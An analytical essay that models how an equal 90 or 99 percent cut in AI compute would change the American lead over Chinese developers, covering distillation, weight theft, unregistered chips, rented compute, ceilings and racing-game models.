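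Training on this material would take little compute by current standards. If a model used 37 billion parameters per token, as R1 does, one pass through the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected would take 2.2 × 10²² operations. That is 0.4 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5's training. It would be about 4 percent of the compute left for a run of that kind after a 90 percent cut, and about 38 percent after a 99 percent cut. Filtering, failed attempts and reinforcement learning would add to this. Anthropic argues in *2028* that Chinese companies need some minimum of compute to distil effectively, but doesn't say how much. A 90 percent cut probably leaves the larger companies above that minimum, but a 99 percent cut might not, at least for campaigns of this size.

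The leaders' shortage of chips wouldn't stop distillation by itself either. If a leader served a tenth as many requests and a distiller kept the same share of them, Alibaba's peak would fall to 300,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, collecting 800,000 exchanges, the number of examples used to train the R1 students, would take under three days. After a 99 percent cut, it would take 27 days.

Leaders might not let distillers keep that share. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against easy access to their products. A cut would shift that balance towards restricting access. Every answer sold to a distiller would use chips that the leader badly needed, and a leader with more paying customers than it could serve would lose little by turning away anyone whose identity it couldn't confirm. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"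 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as defences improve. However, a leader that had lost most of its income might still sell to whoever paid most, and followers short of chips would be even keener to have Claude or GPT answer their customers.

Nobody can cut off access to the open-weight models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index and says its open weights let others fine-tune and distil it. Followers could learn from its full token probabilities without using false accounts. They would have to run the teacher model on their own chips, but if it were the same size as the student, generating the text would take only about a third as much compute as training on it. This would help weaker followers catch up with Moonshot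 much more than it would help Moonshot catch up with Anthropic, since the best open model was itself months behind.

Leaders would also distil their own models. A company left with a tenth of its chips could use its full access to its best model to train a smaller version, then serve more customers or free some chips for research. It could also keep using the full model for its own research after outsiders had lost access. Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter more as models get better at research.

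A 90 percent cut would most likely bring followers closer to the leaders on skills that are easy to test, such as coding and mathematics, but leave them well behind in breadth. How much they gain depends more on the leaders' decisions about access to their models than on the size of the cut. If the leaders shut out distillers early and kept their best models private, followers would have only open models and the answers they had already saved, and the gap might barely narrow.

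### Stolen weights

Theft of a model's weights (its parameters) is the extreme case. A thief gets the whole model, including the broad knowledge that small student models lose when they are distilled from the model's outputs. The theft would immediately close the gap between the two sides' best models. During a 90 percent compute cut, with methods improving sixfold a year, it would save the follower the roughly 31 months needed to match the leader's old model from scratch.

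A cut would also make the stolen model more valuable, because it could remain among the best in the world until the cut ended. The thief could train other models on its outputs with no safeguards and no risk of a ban. The thief wouldn't automatically get the training data, methods or staff needed to build a successor, and the leader would still have ten times as many chips to run the same model.

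## Checking whether the cut is equal in practice

The leader keeps its tenfold advantage in chips after a cut only if both sides lose the same share of their chips. A rule that requires equal cuts may not produce them in practice. After a deep cut, each side has so few chips left that even a small exception can change the ratio substantially.

### Chips outside the register

In the 100-to-10 example, a 90 percent cut should leave the leader with 10 units and the follower with 1. But if one of the follower's ten units is missing from the register of chips that the cut covers, the follower keeps that unit plus a tenth of the other nine, for a total of 1.9. The leader then has about 5.3 times as much compute as the follower, instead of 10 times.

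More generally, if the cut leaves a fraction r of registered compute, and a share h of the follower's compute escapes it, then

new ratio = old ratio × r ÷ (h + (1 − h) × r)

| Share of the follower's compute that escapes | Ratio after a 90% cut | Ratio after a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 16% | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| 33% | 2.5 | 0.3 |

A ratio below 1 means the follower has more working compute than the leader. After a 90 percent cut, the follower would have to hide all its compute to draw level. After a 99 percent cut, it would have to hide only a little over 9 percent, so deeper cuts need a more complete register.

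Exemptions on the leader's side would widen its lead. If its government exempted a tenth of the leader's compute for the armed forces, a 90 percent cut to the rest would leave the leader with 19 units, and the ratio would rise from 10 to 19. If both sides exempted a tenth, the ratio would stay at 10.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the best public breakdown of China's compute supply. It counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations per second.

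| Source of compute | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the compute Chinese models need for training and serving users, and got nearly the same total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled compute higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about as much compute as xAI had at the time, and public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of it. The 16 and 33 percent rows in the first table correspond to these two estimates of the smuggled share, though Epoch AI's estimate leaves out compute that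 Chinese customers rent abroad.

Smuggling has probably already reduced the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, and 10 times as much if it continued.

But Beijing could put smuggled chips on the register without prosecuting its own companies, because exporting them to China broke American rules but selling them inside China is legal. It would be more likely to do so if the agreement didn't punish past smuggling. The chips also belong to many owners, and according to ChinaTalk it's unclear how many of the chips work in large clusters, since Nvidia wouldn't service them. For a single Chinese developer, having a third of its compute escape the cut looks close to a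 worst case.

Chinese-made chips could be a bigger problem for a scheme like Buterin's, because someone has to fit the switch and other countries would have to trust that it works. However, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Chips already in data centres are a problem on both sides. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that registering only new chips isn't enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

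Chips missing from the register should show up as a mismatch between chips sold and chips registered, after allowing for those that have worn out, or between countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, which Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. Scher and colleagues would add electricity monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. A follower's new model could also be evidence of hidden compute if it seemed to need more than the follower was supposed to have, but better methods or distillation could explain that too.

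### Rented chips and who gets what is left

Rented compute makes up over a third of ChinaTalk's total, and Chinese companies rent it openly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use their rented chips for large-scale training, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

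A rule that counted only the chips a developer owned would miss all of this. It would miss even more on the American side, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The cut would have to apply to the machines themselves, regardless of who was using them.

The machines' owners would then decide which customers got the remaining tenth. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. If cloud companies dropped their Chinese customers to serve their other customers, a follower that rented 36 percent of its compute would be left with 0.64 units, and the ratio would rise from 10 to nearly 16. Google and Meta could also favour their own AI laboratories. If a laboratory used half of its parent's chips before the cut and got all the chips its parent had left afterward,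 it would lose 80 percent of its compute instead of 90.

Leaders could buy compute from other users as well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading American laboratories together probably used less than half. Other users would therefore start with most of the compute left after a cut. A leader that doubled its allotment by outbidding them would have 20 units to the follower's 1. A ban on transfers would prevent this, but enforcing it would require a register of who owns and who uses each machine. Without a register, the first signs of such buying would probably be a jump in rental prices and many cancelled contracts.

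### Compute that goes to customers

Even if every developer lost exactly 90 percent of its compute, research compute might not shrink equally. If the leader must use half of its remaining 10 units to serve paying users, it has 5 left for research. If the follower stops serving customers and puts its one remaining unit into research, the leader's advantage in research compute is 5 to 1.

Whether that is a change depends on how the two sides divided their compute before the cut. If each had used half for customers, the leader had 50 units for research and the follower had 5, so the leader's research compute has fallen by 90 percent and the follower's by only 80 percent. If instead the leader stopped serving customers and the follower still gave them half its compute, the ratio of their research compute would be 20 to 1.

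The published figures show that laboratories divide their compute differently, and that the division can shift within a year:

| Company and period | Serving customers | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | less than a third of $8.9 billion | most of the rest |

The OpenAI split is from Epoch AI's explorer, and research took a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI inferred the 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports about the company's finances. The newest figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

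Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6 percent of the research share for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. MiniMax's figure drops to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models. Applying OpenAI's 2024 figure to its 2025 split gives roughly 50 percent for customers, 45 percent for experiments and other research, and 5 percent for final training. (These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations.)

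With those splits, no leader could keep serving its customers as before. OpenAI would have a tenth of its compute left, but serving its customers would take half of the original amount. It would have to turn most of them away even if it stopped all research, so how much research it could still do would depend on how many it turned away.

Leaders probably have more reason than followers to hold on to customers. Anthropic's filing lists about $800 billion in contracts for chips, and it might still have to pay some of that during a cut. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI, and some of them also make money from cloud services and advertising. A Chinese company could give up its AI customers for a year and lose much less than OpenAI or Anthropic would. This difference would narrow the gap in research, though a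 leader could avoid that if it had enough cash or a government were willing to pay its bills.

Audited accounts would show this kind of distortion most directly, since they can separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, but they come out months late. Usage limits, waiting lists and price rises would show up sooner. A follower that suddenly closed its public service would deserve a closer look, because it would have just freed chips for other uses.

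### Ceilings and minimum shares

A government could also slow AI by setting the same limit for everyone. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites.

A ceiling like this cuts compute most for the developers that use the most. OpenAI's GPT-5 used an estimated 66 times the limit, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 about six times. OpenAI would lose 98.5 percent of its compute for such a run and Moonshot 83 percent, which would eliminate OpenAI's eleven-to-one advantage. If methods kept becoming six times more efficient each year and no developer copied another's, Moonshot could match Kimi K2.5 under the limit after about a year, while OpenAI would need 28 months to match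 GPT-5.

The effect also depends on how high the per-run limit is. In the 100-to-10 example, a limit of 50 units affects only the leader and reduces the ratio between the largest runs from 10 to 5. A limit of 10 or less reduces it to 1. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that giving up the American lead is one of the drawbacks of their plan.

Some of the lead would survive, though. The limit applies to single training runs, so a leader with ten times the chips could still do ten times as many runs. It could also keep running its existing models, which the agreement allows. If its methods were four times as good as the follower's, as in the earlier rough estimate, its new models would have four times the effective compute. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better methods, and inspectors would check that monitored runs used only approved ones. These restrictions would slow both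 the leader's progress and the follower's efforts to catch up.

A ceiling on total compute would be harsher than one on the size of each run. If nobody could use more than 5 units for anything, the leader would lose its extra experiments and customers too. To tell which ceiling is in effect, inspectors would need to count all of a company's runs, not just measure the largest.

The AI Futures Project's plan for slowing American companies does not change their total compute but restricts how they use it. The group suggests using at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That would leave about 5 percent for making models more capable. The leader would have 5 units for this and the follower 0.5, so the ratio would still be 10 to 1.

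| Rule | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cut, all compute | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Ceiling of 5 units, all compute | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Minimum shares, compute left for capability research | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |

AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown based on compute "would apply to all frontier companies equally", so a government couldn't use it to punish a company it disliked. This is a fairly convincing point about political abuse, but equal minimum shares can still have unequal effects. Suppose the follower can find outside customers for only 4 of its 10 units. To keep the customers' share at 70 percent, it can run only about 5.7 units and must leave the rest idle. Its capability research then gets 0.29 units, and the ratio rises to about 17. Minimum shares therefore favour companies with many customers. A plain percentage cut can also have unequal effects, by favouring companies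 that are free to drop customers.

Publishing safety research, by contrast, would narrow the lead. AI Futures Project's modelling assumes that safety research advances capabilities about as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them directly. On that assumption, the leader's published work is worth 5 units and the follower's 0.5. If both sides could use all of it, the leader would have the equivalent of 10.5 units of research and the follower 6, a ratio of less than two to one. This is an upper limit on the effect, because companies could withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, and followers would still have to test what they read.

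The required sales to outside customers would also let distillers collect plenty of the models' answers. The plan would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data, but an American rule wouldn't bind Chinese followers. So minimum shares preserve the leader's advantage in chips while making its methods and models easier to copy. Idle chips at smaller companies would suggest the rule was favouring the leader. If followers improved soon after leaders published, especially in areas the publications covered, the rule would probably be helping the followers instead.

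A percentage cut best protects a lead in compute if the register is good. It may also be the easiest to introduce quickly. AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, an international slowdown might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, which is close to what Buterin proposes.

### The exemption for consumer hardware

Buterin would exempt consumer hardware from the cut. This exemption mostly helps whoever has the least industrial compute. Suppose the leader has 100 units of industrial compute and the follower has 10, and each can get another 0.5 units from consumer hardware. A 90 percent cut would leave them with 10.5 and 1.5 units, a ratio of 7, while a 99 percent cut would leave them with 1.5 and 0.6, a ratio of 2.5.

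Half a unit is probably generous for a company that trains large models, since home computers exchange data with each other slowly. They are much more useful for running small open-weight models and trying out ideas that need little compute. Hobbyists, academics and small companies would therefore gain the most, as they would lose access to data centres but keep their own machines. Moonshot would gain less, and OpenAI less still. The allowance of 16 H100-equivalents in the plan by Scher and colleagues has a similar effect, but it helps small laboratories more than hobbyists because that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

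The exemption also becomes more valuable as methods improve. If they improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a home computer could do nine times as much after two years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, and they doubt that monitoring them would be possible or desirable. Signs that the exemption was starting to matter would include unusual bulk orders for gaming graphics cards and a run of capable new models from groups with no registered compute.

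## Estimating the lead after one and two years

In an example that combines these effects, the leader's last model before the cut has an effective compute of 1.0 and the follower's has 0.1. Both developers keep these models and train new ones from scratch on their remaining chips.

| Assumption | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lead before the cut | 10 to 1 | Estimates of America's advantage in compute run from seven to ten times |
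| Compute during the cut | A tenth or a hundredth of the old level, with no growth | Buterin's 90 to 99 percent |
| Progress in methods | 3-fold a year on both sides | A common figure, though newer estimates are higher |
| Gain from copying | 5-fold, for the follower only | All of the leader's fourfold advantage in methods, plus a little extra distillation |
| Compute that escapes the cut | None | A complete register |

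The figure of ten comes from Astral Codex Ten, which also says that the American advantage is growing. The gain from copying is the least certain number in the table. The follower's 0.1 already includes everything it copied before the cut, so the factor of five must be an additional gain. This assumption favors the follower.

If r is the share of compute left, m the yearly gain from methods, s the gain from copying and t the time in years, then

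leader's new model = r × m^t

follower's new model = 0.1 × r × m^t × s

The lead is the leader's best model, old or new, divided by the follower's best. Ignoring the time that training takes, the results are:

| | 90% cut, one year | 90% cut, two years | 99% cut, one year | 99% cut, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's new model | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Follower's new model | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
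| Leader's best model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Follower's best model | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lead | 6.7 | 2.2 | 10 | 10 |

Under a 90 percent cut, the leader's new model is still slightly worse than its old one after two years. The follower's new model is 4.5 times better than its old one, so the lead falls from tenfold to about 2.2-fold. Index points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so a gap of eight points would shrink to about three. Under a 99 percent cut, neither developer beats its old model within two years, so the lead stays tenfold.

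### Why the deeper cut preserves more of the lead

After a 90 percent compute cut, a developer's new models beat its old one only once a tenfold gain from other sources has made up for the missing chips. The leader has to get all of that gain from better methods, which takes 25 months if methods improve threefold a year. The follower gets a fivefold gain from copying, so it needs only a further twofold gain from methods, which takes less than eight months. From then on, the lead shrinks because the follower keeps improving while the leader still relies on its old model. The lead stops shrinking when the leader's new models overtake its old one, and it settles at 2, which is the original lead of ten divided by the fivefold gain from copying.

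After a 99 percent cut, the same thing happens 25 months later. The follower needs a twentyfold gain from methods on top of what it copies, so it doesn't beat its old model until month 33, after a two-year cut has ended.

The tenfold lead after a 99 percent cut is therefore weaker than it looks. It is a lead between two old models. If both developers trained new ones, the leader's would be only twice as good as the follower's, exactly as after the shallower cut, and the difference would start to matter once the chips came back. (A follower with a hundredth of its chips might not manage to copy as much, though, because it would have so little compute for testing what it had learned.)

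### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows the lead when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. A number below 1 means the follower is ahead.

| Change | 90% cut, one year | 90% cut, two years | 99% cut, two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 2.2 | 10 |
| No gain from copying | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tenfold gain from copying | 3.3 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Methods improve 1.4-fold a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
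| Methods improve 6-fold a year | 3.3 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Both sides double their old models by further training | 10 | 4.4 | 10 |
| Follower adds the whole copying gain to its old model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A tenth of the follower's compute escapes the cut | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Follower pools the chips of three equal companies | 2.2 | 0.7 | 7.4 |

The slow rate of 1.4-fold a year accounts for the cut itself slowing the search for better methods. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a 90 percent cut would reduce progress from threefold a year to 1.4-fold. Parrack finds nearly the same relationship, estimating that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast.

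*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes an even tighter connection between compute and progress. In its model, new methods come from compute spent on experiments, and halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete. If compute stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable because it rules out runaway improvement in software alone.

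The AI Futures Project's modelling also suggests that losing experiments slows progress more than losing final training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculated that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, with research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. By contrast, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would postpone an intelligence explosion by about a year. (An intelligence explosion is a runaway speed-up in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them.) In their example company, capability research takes 64 percent of compute, so the limit would cut compute for that research by about three-quarters, which is still a milder cut than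 Buterin's.

Further training of old models can help either side. If both double the effective compute of their old models, the leader's best model rises to 2.0, and the follower needs more effective compute to catch up. But the follower might also be able to train its old model on copied answers and techniques instead of starting from scratch. If the entire fivefold gain worked this way, the follower's old model would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 and the lead would fall to 2, however deep the cut was. The whole gain probably wouldn't transfer, since some methods change a model's design and require new pretraining. But even a twofold gain would halve the lead under a 99 percent cut, which otherwise looks safe for the leader.

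Unregistered compute again matters most under the deeper cut. If a tenth of the follower's chips escape a 99 percent cut, the lead after two years is about 2, which is slightly worse for the leader than under a 90 percent cut that no chips escape.

A government could also move chips between its companies without hiding any. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one laboratory. It estimates that China has enough chips to match leading American training runs, such as those on xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis. A deep cut would make pooling more attractive, because three companies that could each train only a poor model might together train a useful one. If three equal Chinese companies pooled their chips and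 the Americans didn't, the Chinese model would be ahead after two years of a 90 percent cut. American companies could also pool theirs, if competition law and their owners allowed it.

The gain from copying matters most of these assumptions because it sets the level to which the lead eventually falls. The pace of progress in methods mainly determines how soon the lead gets there. Hidden and pooled chips can do more damage, but governments can look for them with inspections and records. Nobody has a good way to measure the gain from copying, and inspections can't control what researchers know.

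A fivefold gain also looks too high, and a total gain of two- or threefold is more plausible. If a 90 percent cut halves the speed of copying, followers learn only about a quarter of the leader's advantage in methods in two years, which is worth a factor of 1.4. Easier distillation from a leader that has stopped advancing might double that factor. Annual progress in methods would fall from six- to tenfold before the cut, according to the better-supported estimates, to roughly twofold during it.

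With those values, a follower that trains from scratch would have a model of 0.08 to 0.12 after two years, hardly better than its old one. Adding the copied skills to the old model would work better, bringing it to 0.2 to 0.3 and leaving a lead of 3.3 to 5. If the leader also doubled its own old model by further training, the lead would be 6.7 to 10. A lead of around five after two years is therefore a better central guess than 2.2. In index points, about 70 percent of the original gap would remain. This is still a rough guess, and it assumes that the register is good and that nobody steals the leader's model.

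### What the published forecasts assume

Most published forecasts consider a slowdown that applies to America but not to China. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American AI development halted. It put the American lead at four to eight months, but expected catching up to take longer because much of China's progress depends on American models and algorithms. Freedom Frequency estimates the lead at six to nine months.

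*America First* considers a stronger form of this dependence, in which Chinese companies can advance quickly only by copying American models. Slowing America might then slow everybody, in which case there would be no need for a treaty. American companies could even delay the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal work by as much, and so keep their lead. The essay fairly describes all this as speculation without much empirical basis.

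Tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the help that Chinese researchers get from American models. An American halt would weaken only some of these sources, since smuggled chips, for instance, would still work. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts don't think training on American models is the only explanation for China's progress, and its headline credits greater efficiency. The larger the homegrown part is, the sooner China would catch up with a halted America. Under a uniform cut, the homegrown part would slow too, because Chinese researchers would lose chips.

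Anthropic's forecasts depend more on access to chips. *2028* forecasts a lead of 12 to 24 months, or near-parity if the United States leaves the loopholes in its export controls open and lets distillation continue. The company argues that discovering better methods takes compute, so an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in methods over time. A uniform cut would preserve the ratio of chips but slow this process, since both sides would run far fewer experiments. It would also stop the compute ratio from growing, and the lead of 12 to 24 months partly depends on that growth.

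Dario Amodei is more hopeful about slowing down than that forecast might suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Much of his argument depends on coordination. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The steps need not come strictly in that order, but China would be free to continue at full speed until the third succeeds.

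Amodei doesn't want Buterin's cut either. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and said that coordination with China should go together with continued export controls. These controls would increase America's share of the world's chips while everyone slowed down. An equal percentage cut would not increase that share, so Amodei's confidence about the lead doesn't directly apply to such a cut.

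Parrack also thinks the United States has room to slow down, but for a different reason. With nine times China's compute, it could match China's research speed using a fraction of its chips, or extend its lead by using twice as much compute on research as China. Either way, the rest would be available for safety, security and customers. A uniform cut would preserve the nine-to-one ratio but remove most of this surplus. The United States could still use more compute on research than China, but only by neglecting nearly all of its customers.

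Critics think any slowdown helps China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models everyone else builds on, and he thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump also rejected a slowdown because America had to stay ahead of China. Hsiao adds that Amodei concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable.

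A cut that bound China would address the worry about superintelligence, because China's attempt to build it would also slow, but it would do less about open models. Leavy cites three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months, and people who had downloaded a model could keep running it on exempt consumer hardware while American companies rationed access to theirs. China might therefore gain users during a cut even if its best model came no closer to America's.

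### Why a one-sided halt is a poor guide

In a one-sided halt, the follower keeps all its chips and buys more. Suppose that each year its compute grows 3.3-fold, like the world's stock of AI chips, and its methods improve threefold. Its effective compute then grows about tenfold a year, and it matches the halted leader in twelve months even if it copies nothing new. With the fivefold gain from copying, it catches up in less than four months.

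Under a 90 percent cut for both sides, the same follower has a tenth of its chips and can't add to them. Training from scratch, it matches the leader's old model after 33 months with the fivefold gain from copying, or after 50 months without it. By month 33, the leader has a new model twice as good as its old one. The one-sided halt therefore overstates how fast a follower would catch up under a cut, by a factor of four without copying and about nine with it.

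The comparison also gives a reason to doubt the fivefold gain. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year already allows for copying, yet it is much closer to the calculation with no extra gain than to the one with a fivefold gain. This is weak evidence, since the group may also expect China's own progress to be slower than threefold a year.

The leader's options when its lead shrinks also depend on whether it halted alone or under an agreement. If the United States halted alone, it could start again if China came too close, as the AI Futures Project points out, so its lead would determine how long it could wait. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. Under a cut that binds both sides, the length of the agreement determines the time available,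 and even a developer with a small lead can wait. But the leader can't simply restart its machines if a rival comes close. If it suspects hidden chips, it has to persuade the other parties or break the agreement.

Followers would also have less to distill after a 90 percent cut, because leaders would have far fewer answers to sell than under one version of the AI Futures Project's halt. In that version, companies would spend all their compute on serving customers, which would give followers plenty of answers to train on.

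### Could better security make the lead larger?

All these estimates assume that rivals do not obtain the leader's model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take most of it overnight by stealing weights, copying secret methods or distilling models. He cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND and writes that the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help. The AI Futures Project argues that if companies race to superhuman AI at this level of security, China could have the same systems almost immediately. Slowing capability development while improving security as fast as possible could therefore produce a larger lead at the capability level where it matters most.

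Whether this works for a cut depends on how much of the gap the cut preserves. Suppose that theft closes the gap completely. The expected gap is larger with the cut if

chance of avoiding theft with the cut × gap with the cut > chance of avoiding theft without it × gap without it

If the gap would have stayed at eight points without the cut, and the 90 percent cut reduces it to the three points of the worked example, the chance of avoiding theft has to rise almost threefold, for example from 25 to 72 percent, which would be hard for a security programme to achieve in two years. If the lead falls only to five points, the chance has to rise from 25 to about 36 percent, which seems much more achievable. Under a 99 percent cut that keeps the lead at ten points, any improvement in security is enough.

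A cut would also limit what a thief could steal. Without a cut, at tenfold growth a year, the leaders' best model after two years would have a hundred times as much effective compute as their best model at the start. During a 90 percent cut, a thief would get something close to the model that existed at the start. But the thief would have up to two years to try to steal that same model, and would need to succeed only once.

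Security work needs engineers, money and new procedures more than it needs AI chips, so the cut itself wouldn't slow it much. The loss of customers might, because a company that had just given up most of its income would have to pay for its largest ever security programme, unless its government paid. The protection would have to be in place before anyone trained a much better model.

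## Racing pressure when the cut ends

When the cut ends, each developer has to decide how fast to use the restored compute. A leader that is far ahead can spend months testing a new model and still release it first, while a leader with a close rival may fear that it would lose the race by waiting that long. This is the usual reason for wanting a wide gap, but researchers have built several formal models of such races, and in some of them a wide gap is more dangerous than a narrow one.

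### A lead as room for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the clearest case for a wide gap. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

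Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the top team leads the next one by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team has to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The leader can take precautions up to the point where the two are equal:

s − Δ = s × (1 − e), which gives s = Δ ÷ e

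with a maximum of 1. More precautions than that would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake.

Applying this to a compute cut requires an exchange rate between capability and safety, which nobody has measured. Suppose that dropping every precaution would gain a developer ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The chance of disaster is then:

| Lead at the restart | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
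|---|---|---|
| 8 points, as before the cut | 20% | 0% |
| 5.6 points, about 70 percent of the old lead | 44% | 0% |
| 3 points, after a great deal of copying | 70% | 40% |

The percentages mean little because they follow from an invented exchange rate, but the pattern is more informative. Losing 30 percent of the lead more than doubles the danger between bitter rivals but makes no difference between milder ones. The right-hand column would also apply to bitter rivals if dropping all precautions gained them only five points. A lead therefore matters most when rivals hate to lose and cutting corners saves a lot of time.

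The model is greatly simplified. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and the more capable team always wins, so the follower never gambles. The teams also cannot observe each other and respond.

### When the follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states in which the follower can choose to deploy a risky technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level in each round. Each also decides whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology, which can be only as capable as its knowledge allows. Deploying the most capable version it can is riskier than deploying a less capable one, except at level 3, where there is no risk. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, losing the race gives −e, where e is less than 1, and winning gives 0.

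A follower at level 1 has no spare capability, so anything it deploys is at its limit. If it reaches level 2, it can deploy something equally capable with a margin of safety. In one of the paper's examples, catching up reduces the chance of disaster per attempt from 11 percent to 1 percent.

Whether the follower would deploy at all while it is behind depends on two things: how much it minds losing, and how likely its weaker technology is to settle the race. (Settling the race includes causing a disaster.) Multiplying the two gives three cases:

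- If the product is high, the follower gambles, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie.
- If it is moderate, the follower waits until it has caught up, and a tie is more dangerous.
- If it is very low, nobody deploys anything until it is safe.

This result holds only for certain ranges of risk and speed of learning, and Stafford and colleagues look at the safest way the two sides could play. Still, the result undermines the idea that a wider lead is always safer. The most dangerous follower is one that still has a chance of winning. Such a follower can make the leader more reckless too, because the leader may hurry to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

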